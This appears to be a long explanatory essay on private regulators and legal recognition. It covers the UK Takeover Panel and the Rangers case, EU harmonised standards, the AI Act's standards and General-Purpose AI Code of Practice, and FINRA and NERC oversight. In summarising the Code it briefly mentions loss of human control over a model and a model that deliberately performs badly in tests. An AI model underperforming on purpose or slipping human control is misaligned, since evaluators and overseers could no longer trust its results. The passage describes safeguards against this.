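In November 2005 the Takeover Panel's *The Implementation of the Takeovers Directive* (2005) listed what it considered essential to keep:

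- control over its own organisation and procedures;
- its independence;
- its existing relationship with the firms and people it regulated;
- a low risk of tactical litigation during bids;
- the power to decide which companies and transactions it covered beyond the Directive's minimum;
- a single Code containing all the detailed rules.

The power to go beyond the minimum mattered because the Directive covered only public offers to shareholders, not schemes of arrangement, in which a court approves the takeover after the shareholders have voted. The Panel was satisfied with the government's bill and expected the new law to make little difference to its daily work.

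### What Part 28 gives the Panel

Part 28 of the *Companies Act 2006* (sections 942 to 965) put the Panel's functions into law.

| Sections | What the Act provides | Effect on the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| 943–944 | The Panel must make rules that carry out general principles in the Act, and may make others on takeovers and mergers. It must publish its rules and give reasons when it waives one. | Adds power, within Parliament's principles |
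| 945 | Its rulings on the rules are binding, subject to review and appeal. | Adds power |
| 946 | The rules may let it order someone to stop a breach, or to wait while it decides. | Adds power |
| 947–949 | It may demand documents and information, except legally privileged material. Unauthorised disclosure of what it receives can be a crime. | Adds power, with restraints |
| 951 | People affected by a decision can ask a Hearings Committee to review it, then appeal to an independent Takeover Appeal Board. | Restrains power |
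| 952 | The rules may let it punish breaches. Before using a new kind of sanction, it must consult on a policy and publish it. | Adds power, with a restraint |
| 954 | The rules may let it order compensation when someone breaks a rule that requires a payment. | Adds a narrow power |
| 955 | It may ask a court to order someone to comply. | Adds power, subject to the court's discretion |
| 957–959 | It may charge fees, and the Secretary of State may create a levy to fund it. | Adds income, but ministers set the levy |
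| 961 | Neither the Panel nor its staff are liable in damages for their regulatory work, unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights. | Protects it from lawsuits |

The Panel's rule-making power also helps to define a criminal offence. Under section 953, a bidder commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly publishes an offer document that breaks certain Panel rules and has not taken all reasonable steps to comply.

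The Act controls the Panel's procedures more closely than its membership. It requires the Panel to separate jobs that it used to combine. In 1986 Donaldson observed that the Panel wrote the rules, interpreted them, investigated breaches and imposed penalties. Now a committee must make all the rules except those on fees, and nobody who has ever belonged to it may sit on the Hearings Committee or the Appeal Board. Part 28 does not prescribe who sits on the Panel or who appoints them, and it has no equivalent of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's test for an accounting body's trustees. It also places no agency above the Panel, unlike the American system for self-regulatory organisations.

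Several provisions keep disputes out of court. Only the Panel can ask a court to stop a breach of the Code. A rival bidder or a shareholder cannot sue for damages merely because someone broke a rule, and a breach does not by itself undo a completed takeover. Someone with a complaint must therefore persuade the Panel to act. Judicial review remains available, and the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* refer to the restraint the judges showed in Datafin.

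The levy gives ministers some influence over the Panel's income. The Secretary of State sets the rate after considering the Panel's other income, and may charge only those who could be directly affected by its work or who have a substantial interest in it. Parliament must approve any change in who pays.

When Britain left the European Union, the government kept this system but amended the Act so that the general principles come from a schedule to the Act instead of the Directive.

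### David King and the Rangers shares

The Panel first used its power to seek a court order in 2017, in a dispute over the company that owned Rangers, the Glasgow football club. The Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019) sets out what happened.

On December 31, 2014, George Letham and two other investors bought a large block of Rangers shares, which took their holding to 19.7 per cent. Letham emailed David King, a businessman living abroad who was also buying shares, to warn him that they would have to make a mandatory offer if their combined stake reached 30 per cent. King told his brokers to buy more shares than Letham had suggested, through a company owned by a family trust. By January 2, 2015, the four men together held 34.05 per cent. King later became chairman of Rangers.

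A week later King told an official from the Executive that he had not discussed the purchases with Letham beforehand. His brokers then produced emails that proved he had. In June 2016 the Executive ruled that the four had acted in concert and that King must offer 20p for each remaining share, a total of about £11 million according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges publish reasons for rejecting Rangers chairman's appeal against court order*. The Hearings Committee upheld the ruling that December, and the Appeal Board did the same in March 2017. The Board gave King until April 12 to announce an offer, but he let the deadline pass.

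The Panel then applied to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, under section 955. *Goldilocks (Control) and the Three Bears*, an article on the case, recalls doubts that the Panel would ever use the section, because doing so would let judges examine its "regulatory monopoly". King argued that he could not access the trust's money, and that an offer would be pointless because the shares were trading above 20p. In December 2017 the court ordered him to make the offer, and its appeal judges confirmed the order in February 2018.

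Davies explains that the appeal judges saw their job as enforcing the Panel's rulings, not rehearing the case. They treated its findings of fact as binding unless the decisions contained serious errors on their face. They expected to refuse an order only rarely, mainly when circumstances had changed since the ruling. They trusted the Panel this much partly because independent people with legal expertise had already heard King's appeals. Section 951, which restrains the Panel, therefore helped it win in court. But the judges rejected the Panel's claim that they had no discretion to refuse an order.

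Once the court ordered him to act, King found the money within weeks, through a dividend from a company he had founded. He still failed to obtain the confirmation the Code requires from a bank or adviser that the cash was available. The Panel began proceedings for contempt of court in April 2018, and in November King promised the court that a proper offer would follow. A company linked to his family published the offer on January 25, 2019. It lapsed because acceptances, together with the group's own shares, came to 47.12 per cent, short of the 50 per cent it needed.

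In October 2019 the Hearings Committee declared that King was unlikely to comply with the Code, which triggered four years of cold-shouldering. The Executive had asked for at least five years. The committee took into account that he had no earlier breaches and had invested out of love for the club, and it found no clear evidence that other shareholders had suffered significantly.

The case shows that a court order could make someone comply when the Panel's own rulings had not. The process took just over four years from the share purchases to the offer, and the University of Oxford's *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions* (2019) calls it "a protracted war of attrition". The courts account for only part of that time, since the Executive took 17 months to reach its first ruling and the internal appeals took another nine months.

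The dispute also exposed a weakness in cold-shouldering. In *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why*, Armour and Skeel (2006) had expected the threat of losing professional advisers to preserve the Panel's authority over foreign investors. But that threat works on people who need London's markets repeatedly, and King did not. He resisted hiring experienced advisers until his promise to the court obliged him to.

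### Why financiers wrote the British rules

In the United States, Delaware judges make much of the law on takeovers, and they give directors considerable freedom to fight off a bid. One common explanation is that states compete to attract companies, and managers choose the state whose law suits them. Armour and Skeel argue that who made the rules mattered more.

In London, investment bankers and institutions such as pension funds worked close together and shared an interest in the rules. British tax law had encouraged people to save through pension funds, which helped institutions build up large shareholdings. Company managers were poorly organised and had little say, and the resulting Code favours shareholders.

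American institutions had less opportunity to do the same. Federal laws of the 1930s and earlier limited what financial firms could do and made it hard for them to coordinate, and Congress barred the New York Stock Exchange from regulating some of the matters that London handled privately. That left the courts to regulate takeovers. Judges can decide only the cases brought to them. Armour and Skeel argue that directors have an advantage in takeover litigation, so the decisions came to favour them over time.

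Their best evidence comes from Britain itself, where judges had also made law that favoured managers before the Code existed. This comparison makes it less likely that national differences explain everything, although British share ownership was changing over the same period. Their history of the Panel relies on old newspapers and on interviews with its members, who had an obvious interest in presenting their system well.

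This history supports the criticism that the Code favours the institutions that shaped it. Armour and Skeel accept that institutional investors' interests largely drove the rules, but reply that the British system seems quicker, cheaper and more certain than litigation. They also think the ban on defensive tactics is probably better than the American approach, though they admit that the research does not settle the matter. The Code also requires equal treatment, so a pension fund cannot demand a better price than a small shareholder receives. This answers the charge that the Code favours large investors over small ones, but not the complaint that employees and managers had too little influence.

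Financiers also still help judge cases. The nine people who decided King's punishment included two independent members, as well as employees of Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the investment firm M&G. The M&G employee held the seat of the Confederation of British Industry, which represents business in general.

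## How can following a private standard count as obeying European law?

Unlike the Takeover Code, which binds everyone who takes part in a bid, European technical standards are voluntary, and a company can obey the law without following them. For example, European law forbids toys for children under three to have parts small enough to choke on, but it gives no measurements. Under a private standard, EN 71-1, no part may fit entirely inside a small cylinder 31.7 millimetres across. If a toymaker follows the standard, the law presumes that its toys meet the duties the standard covers. A toymaker may use another method, but must then have an approved outside body examine the toy.

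This division of labour dates from 1985. Until then, European governments had themselves tried to agree on the technical details of products, and a single law could take years. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a note on a case about building stone, explains that under the New Approach the legislature sets only the essential requirements and private organisations work out the details.

### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

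The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out the procedure. It recognises three European standards bodies: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical goods and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, while companies can join ETSI directly.

The procedure begins with a law that states essential requirements. The Commission then consults the three standards bodies and the European groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. It asks one or more of the bodies to write a standard, specifying what the standard must cover and setting a deadline, though a committee of member states can block the request. The standards body has a month to say whether it accepts, and may refuse because it is a private organisation.

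A technical committee of experts writes the draft. At CEN and CENELEC, anyone interested can then comment through a national standards body during a public enquiry. The national bodies there normally vote on the final text. Since a 2022 amendment, only delegates of the national bodies can accept a Commission request or adopt the resulting standard. The change mattered most at ETSI, where companies, including foreign ones, had been able to vote.

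A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three bodies adopts at the Commission's request. The Commission and the standards body then assess whether the text fulfils the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal "without delay". The reference gives only the standard's number and title, but it creates the presumption of conformity.

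The Commission must approve each new edition of a harmonised standard, as it does with international accounting standards, so the method combines a presumption with endorsement. Unlike the accounting standards, a harmonised standard remains optional after approval.

A member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection if it thinks a standard falls short of the law. It must explain its reasons in detail. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to cite the standard, refuse to cite it, restrict the citation or withdraw it. The Commission once excluded the clause on driver visibility from its citation of a standard on earth-moving machinery, so following that clause gave manufacturers no presumption that they had complied with the law. Companies and members of the public cannot start this procedure, but they can comment on draft standards. Inspectors can still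 act against a product that follows a standard if it proves dangerous.

### A cracked building in Ireland

In 2005 James Elliott Construction put up a building in Ireland that cracked because of the crushed stone under its floor. The repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt. Their contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a European harmonised standard (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The Irish Supreme Court asked the European Union's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a text written by a private body, and how far the text should decide the dispute.

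In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of European Union law once the Commission has published a reference to it. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and monitored the work, and the standard had no legal effect until the Commission published the reference. The Court could therefore interpret it in the same way as a directive. Cuccuru argues in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* that the ruling opened the way for the European courts to become more involved in technical standardisation.

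But the Court held that the standard did not settle the contract dispute. The presumption of conformity exists to let products circulate freely between member states, and it does not prove that a seller delivered goods of the quality the buyer was owed. The Irish courts could also rely on evidence other than the tests in the standard. The Colorado Supreme Court had taken a similar view of an electrical code in Telecky.

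The ruling made the European Commission more careful. In a reply of February 12, 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in European institutions, the Commission listed the changes it had made since. It had written guidance for officials who check standards, revised its template for requesting standards, and moved its citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It said one aim was to avoid legal challenges. The standards' legal status also raises the question of whether the public should have free access to their text, which the Court addressed in 2024.

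### Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies this method to software that learns from data. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots.

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act covers harmonised standards for both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has cited is presumed to comply with the Act, but only for the duties the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" is valuable because many duties are vague. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Following standards can also spare a provider an outside inspection. The provider of a high-risk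 biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications.

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the private bodies fail. The Commission must first have asked for a standard, and the bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that did not comply with the request or did not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no suitable standard to cite and expect none within a reasonable time.

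Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they put more pressure on providers to comply, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal a specification if it later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, so the Act treats private drafting as the normal route even after the private bodies have failed.

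Article 41 lets the Commission write the rule itself, through common specifications, a bargaining tool the SEC also has in accounting. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to use this power at that stage, although the standards were late. It was considering guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment.

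### Late standards and a later deadline

CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked the two bodies to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission issued a new request that year to match the final Act.

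In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission recalled that they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The Commission considered it as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, but found it unsuitable because the two texts had different objectives and used "risk" in different senses. The Act mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the organisation.

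In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work, including allowing a draft that passed the public enquiry to be published without the usual final vote. That vote is one of the checks that justify giving private standards legal effect.

The first result was EN 18286, on quality management. The draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026), went to public enquiry on October 30, 2025. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission cited the finished standard in October 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect from October 14. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard the Commission cited under the AI Act.

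The citation creates a presumption only for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning policies, procedures and clear responsibilities inside the company. A provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to organise its work as the law requires, but its product is not presumed to be accurate enough or safe from attack.

Following a European standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission has cited that standard. In January 2026 ETSI released EN 304 223, which contains 13 principles for securing AI systems from their design to the end of their use, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). Companies can follow it as good practice, and it may help them explain their security to a regulator. But the Commission had not cited any standard under the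 AI Act when ETSI released EN 304 223, so following it did not shift the burden of proof.

The delay also affected the law. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices a year later. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* explains that companies would have faced these duties before the technical specifications were finished. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities and inspection bodies needed to enforce them.

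*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than those dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so further delays at JTC 21 will not automatically change when the law applies. They could still vote to postpone the duties again, and companies that want this have a reason to keep the committee's work slow.

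Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. For these models, the AI Act had already provided a temporary substitute for standards.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

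Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also evaluate each model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act therefore made standardised evaluation a legal duty before any harmonised standard for it existed. The Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC did not include such a standard, since it covered only high-risk systems.

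Codes of practice are meant to be used until standards are available. Under Article 56, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, encourages and helps organise the drafting of codes. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and academics, civil society groups and others may support the process. If an adequate code had not been ready by August 2, 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

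The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines private and public rule-writing. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand participants could comment on successive drafts, and model providers also met the experts in separate workshops. The Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025, and on August 1 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate. No standards body adopted the Code, no legislature voted on it, and each company decides whether to sign.

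Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to consider four dangers in particular:

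- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must evaluate their models for these risks with methods that are at least state of the art. They can use, for example, sets of test questions, red-teaming (in which testers try to make the model misbehave) and uplift studies (which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help). They must also explore the model without a fixed test, to find unexpected behaviour.

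The Code's appendix on evaluation requires rigorous model testing. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results, which should also hold outside the test setting. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with at least the skill and effort they would expect of a malicious user, and must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already passed an assessment, or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The company reports the results to the AI Office.

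These rules set out the method in detail but contain no pass mark. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, though the AI Office can question its reasoning. Two companies could therefore run equally careful tests, get the same result and reach different decisions about releasing their models.

Because the Code is worded generally, it has already needed legal interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It interprets the words by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as a court would interpret a statute, and adds a checklist for companies. Signatories therefore have reason to treat the Code much like legislation, even though it is voluntary.

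Signing a code of practice gives a provider less legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only following the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by adequate alternative means. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice keep to it, and that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information.

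| Route | Who writes the text | Benefit of following it | What a company that departs from it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited it | Show compliance in another way |
| Common specification (Article 41) | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | Justify its solution as at least equivalent |
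| Code of practice (Article 56) | Experts and participants whom the AI Office brings together | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Show the Commission adequate alternative means |

The difference has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, but signatories can still be fined. A company could follow the Code and still break the Act if the Code omitted one of the company's legal duties. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into possible gaps of this kind, including on energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

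### Companies, engineers and value judgements

Critics say that companies dominate JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in early 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 members it looked at represented companies or consultancies, while 9 per cent came from civil society.

The Commission replied with a different figure. In March 2025 a group within JTC 21 began a survey of the committee's members, and in the results civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts use different categories, so a consultant might count as a business representative in one and as an independent in the other. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference, because the survey results are on a password-protected platform and the official list of members does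 not give their employers.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Commission that there were no public minutes or lists of participants. The Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct includes transparency. But the Commission later told the Ombudsman that the same code restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they worked for. The code is therefore weak evidence that the process is open.

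The Commission's defence of industry's role is stronger. Companies have much of the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards, so a committee without them might write tests that nobody could carry out. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to allow companies on the committee, but it does not justify withholding their names from the public.

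The European Union also funds groups that can challenge industry in standard-setting. Its grants average about €1.4 million a year for ANEC, €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €833,000 for an environmental coalition and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The grants support their work on all standards, not only those on AI. The funding has given them some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation chairs the group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition mostly monitors the AI work. The Commission accepts that these organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

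The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after Corporate Europe Observatory complained (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). In a letter of April 30, 2026, the Ombudsman credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work, but treated transparency as an unresolved problem (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On November 27 she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

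Even a balanced and open committee would have to make choices that are not purely technical. Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants, and correcting the software's bias against older people makes its predictions less accurate overall. The AI Act requires providers to deal with bias and to achieve appropriate accuracy, but does not specify how much accuracy to give up to reduce bias. If a standard sets a number, the committee has decided how much unfairness the law allows, but if it only requires companies to choose a number and record their reasons, each company decides.

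The Commission will assess the AI standards against a checklist that makes this problem harder. Under this checklist, standards should not interpret the law, but they should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can hardly meet both criteria when the law leaves the choice open.

The Commission's main answer is that it controls citation, so engineers cannot give their own judgement legal effect. It can refuse to cite a standard that protects people too little, and a member state or the Parliament can object to one already cited. But the Commission also says that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the law's requirements. When the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, several numbers might qualify, and the committee's choice among them would stand.

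## Who checks a recognised body, and how can its decisions be challenged?

The European Commission can refuse to cite a harmonised standard, but it does not supervise the committee that wrote it. American agencies keep closer control over two private bodies, one for securities brokers and one for the electricity grid, because both can punish people as well as write rules. Legislatures and courts can also require open procedures and public access to the rules, give people a right of appeal, or threaten to withdraw recognition.

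### A private regulator for brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The Securities Exchange Act 1934 requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses its business, and a person it bars cannot work for any other member firm.

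FINRA gets most of its income from members' fees, and it also keeps the fines it collects. A regulator that profits from fines has a motive to impose them. To address this, FINRA spends the fines only on particular projects, such as technology and investor education, and publishes an account of those projects each year.

The SEC must ensure that each self-regulatory organisation complies with the Act and advances its policies, as the SEC's *2019 19b-4 Supporting Statement* (2019) explains. Under section 19(b) of the Act (U.S. Code, *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*), FINRA must file every proposed rule or amendment with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC then has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer inquiry. If the SEC misses the deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

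The SEC must approve any rule FINRA proposes that is consistent with the Act, even if it would have preferred a different one. It can also amend FINRA's existing rules, but only through its own rule-making procedure. Changes to fees and some other minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

### One rule from proposal to approval

A customer makes a day trade by buying and selling the same security on the same day. Until 2026, a customer who borrowed from a broker to trade and made four or more day trades within five business days generally had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA began reviewing this rule in 2024 and consulted its member firms extensively, according to King & Spalding's *FINRA Adopts Sweeping Changes to Margin Requirements for Day Trading* (2026).

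On December 29, 2025, FINRA asked the SEC to let it abolish the minimum. Customers would instead need enough of their own money in the account to support the risks they took at any point in the day. A broker could block trades that would break this limit, or calculate any shortfall when the market closed. If a customer made a habit of not covering shortfalls promptly, the broker would have to stop lending to them for up to 90 days.

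The SEC published the proposal on January 14, 2026 and took comments until February 4. Most commenters supported the change, including many small investors and the brokers Robinhood and Charles Schwab. Some argued the minimum favoured the wealthy. Others said it could trap people in losing positions, because selling the same day might put them over the limit on day trades.

The association of state securities regulators objected that free trading apps and social media were encouraging inexperienced people to gamble, that brokers would have too much discretion, and that FINRA should have collected more evidence. FINRA replied on March 18 that brokers already monitored risk in real time and that it had consulted widely for its review.

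The SEC approved the rule on April 14, the last day of the 90-day period. It responded to the state regulators' objections in its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026). The SEC accepted that apps and social media did not make day trading safer, but it found that the new rule kept the old protections and covered a risk the old one had missed, from options traded on the day they expire. The change took effect on June 4 (FINRA, 2026).

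The process took 15 weeks from filing to approval and left a public record of the main arguments. But the SEC reviewed FINRA's case rather than conducting its own investigation. When the state regulators asked for more evidence, the SEC relied mainly on the rule's design and on advances in technology. An agency that depends on a private body's expertise will often find it hard to go beyond reviewing that body's case.

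### Appealing a penalty

A broker whom FINRA accuses of misconduct first has a hearing before a FINRA panel and can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it. After that, the broker can go to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

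John Saad's case shows how thorough and slow such a review can be. In 2006 Saad, a broker in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and for a phone he had bought for someone else. FINRA barred him from the industry for life, and the SEC upheld the bar. In 2013 the court of appeals in Washington sent the case back because the SEC had overlooked points in his favour, including that his employer had already dismissed him. In 2017 the court sent it back again for the SEC to decide whether the bar protected the public or merely punished him. The court upheld the bar in 2020, 14 years after the false claims. Few brokers could afford to fight for so long, and some have instead challenged FINRA's powers as unconstitutional.

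### Electricity standards that the government cannot rewrite

In August 2003 a power failure left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress responded in 2005 with section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which made such standards compulsory and required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce them. In 2006 FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body.

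NERC's standards bind grid operators and power companies only after FERC approves them. FERC must consider whether a standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest, and must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. If it disapproves, it sends the standard back. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, but unlike the SEC, it cannot write or amend one itself.

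In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to produce a standard on physical security within 90 days, and NERC delivered it in May. The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC thought the word "widespread" was unclear and might exclude important sites. It approved the standard in November 2014 but could not remove the word itself, so it told NERC to do so. FERC approved the corrected version in July 2015.

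This arrangement prevents officials without engineering experience from writing rules that could damage the grid. It also lets the industry resist, because companies and other interested groups vote on NERC's drafts. In 2024 they voted down a draft on how wind, solar and battery plants should behave during faults, although FERC had ordered a standard and set a deadline. NERC's trustees used a special power to override the normal procedure, and a revised version passed that autumn. Without such a power, the industry could block a FERC order by repeatedly voting no.

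### Open procedure, and records the public cannot demand

An agency's approval is easier to trust when outsiders can see what the agency is approving and why. The securities law requires the SEC to publish each rule FINRA proposes and take comments on it. Section 215 requires NERC's own procedures to provide for notice, public comment, openness and a balance of interests. The accounting body FASB debates its standards in public meetings and publishes its reasons with each standard, along with those of any members who dissented.

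Many of the duties Congress has placed on agencies do not apply to private bodies. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, and the Government in the Sunshine Act requires bodies like the SEC to open many of their meetings to the public. FINRA is not an agency, so neither Act applies to it, and its board can meet in private.

The Supreme Court limited the right to records further in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A group of doctors wanted the raw data from a study that had linked certain diabetes drugs to deaths from heart disease. A federal department had paid for the study and had the right to obtain the data, and another agency had relied on the results. The Court held that the data belonged to the private researchers and were not agency records, because the government had never obtained them. An agency can therefore keep a private body's files from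 the public by choosing not to collect them.

People can ask the SEC for documents that FINRA has given it, although exemptions for commercial secrets and financial supervision may prevent their release. In 2004 the SEC's *Fair Administration and Governance of Self-Regulatory Organizations* proposed to make these organisations disclose more about their governance and report regularly on their regulatory work, but the SEC never adopted the proposal.

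Public comment can also come too late to matter. FINRA had been discussing the day-trading rule with brokers since 2024, and outsiders then had three weeks to comment on a finished draft. The state regulators complained that FINRA's earlier review was no substitute for proper consultation.

### A right to read the law

People who can comment on a draft standard may still have to pay for the final text. Carl Malamud, an American campaigner for free access to the law, runs Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit organisation that has challenged this in the United States and Europe.

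In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on a test for nickel that rubs off products. They asked the Commission because the European law on public access to documents applies to it but not to private standards bodies. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Union's General Court agreed in 2021.

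The Court of Justice overturned that decision on March 5, 2024. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of European law, as it had held in James Elliott, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, calls the judgment a landmark.

The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards are protected by copyright. The Advocate General, one of its advisers, had proposed that they should not be. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow that proposal (*Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question*, 2024). The two bodies argued that people who obtain a standard may still need permission to copy or reuse it, according to Euronews (2024). The campaigners' lawyers said the judgment would require "a full reset"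 of the European system.

The judgment soon led to a dispute over international standards, which many European standards incorporate. In December 2024 the global standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission for releasing their texts. According to *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they complained that the Commission had not consulted them or considered whether the reasons for disclosing harmonised standards also applied to international ones.

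On April 21, 2026, the Court of Justice dealt with international standards in another case. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that cigarettes on sale in the Netherlands broke European limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. A directive requires laboratories to measure these emissions by ISO methods, which the Official Journal had never published. The foundation objected to the methods because the testing machines leave open the holes in a cigarette's filter, while smokers cover many of them with their fingers and lips.

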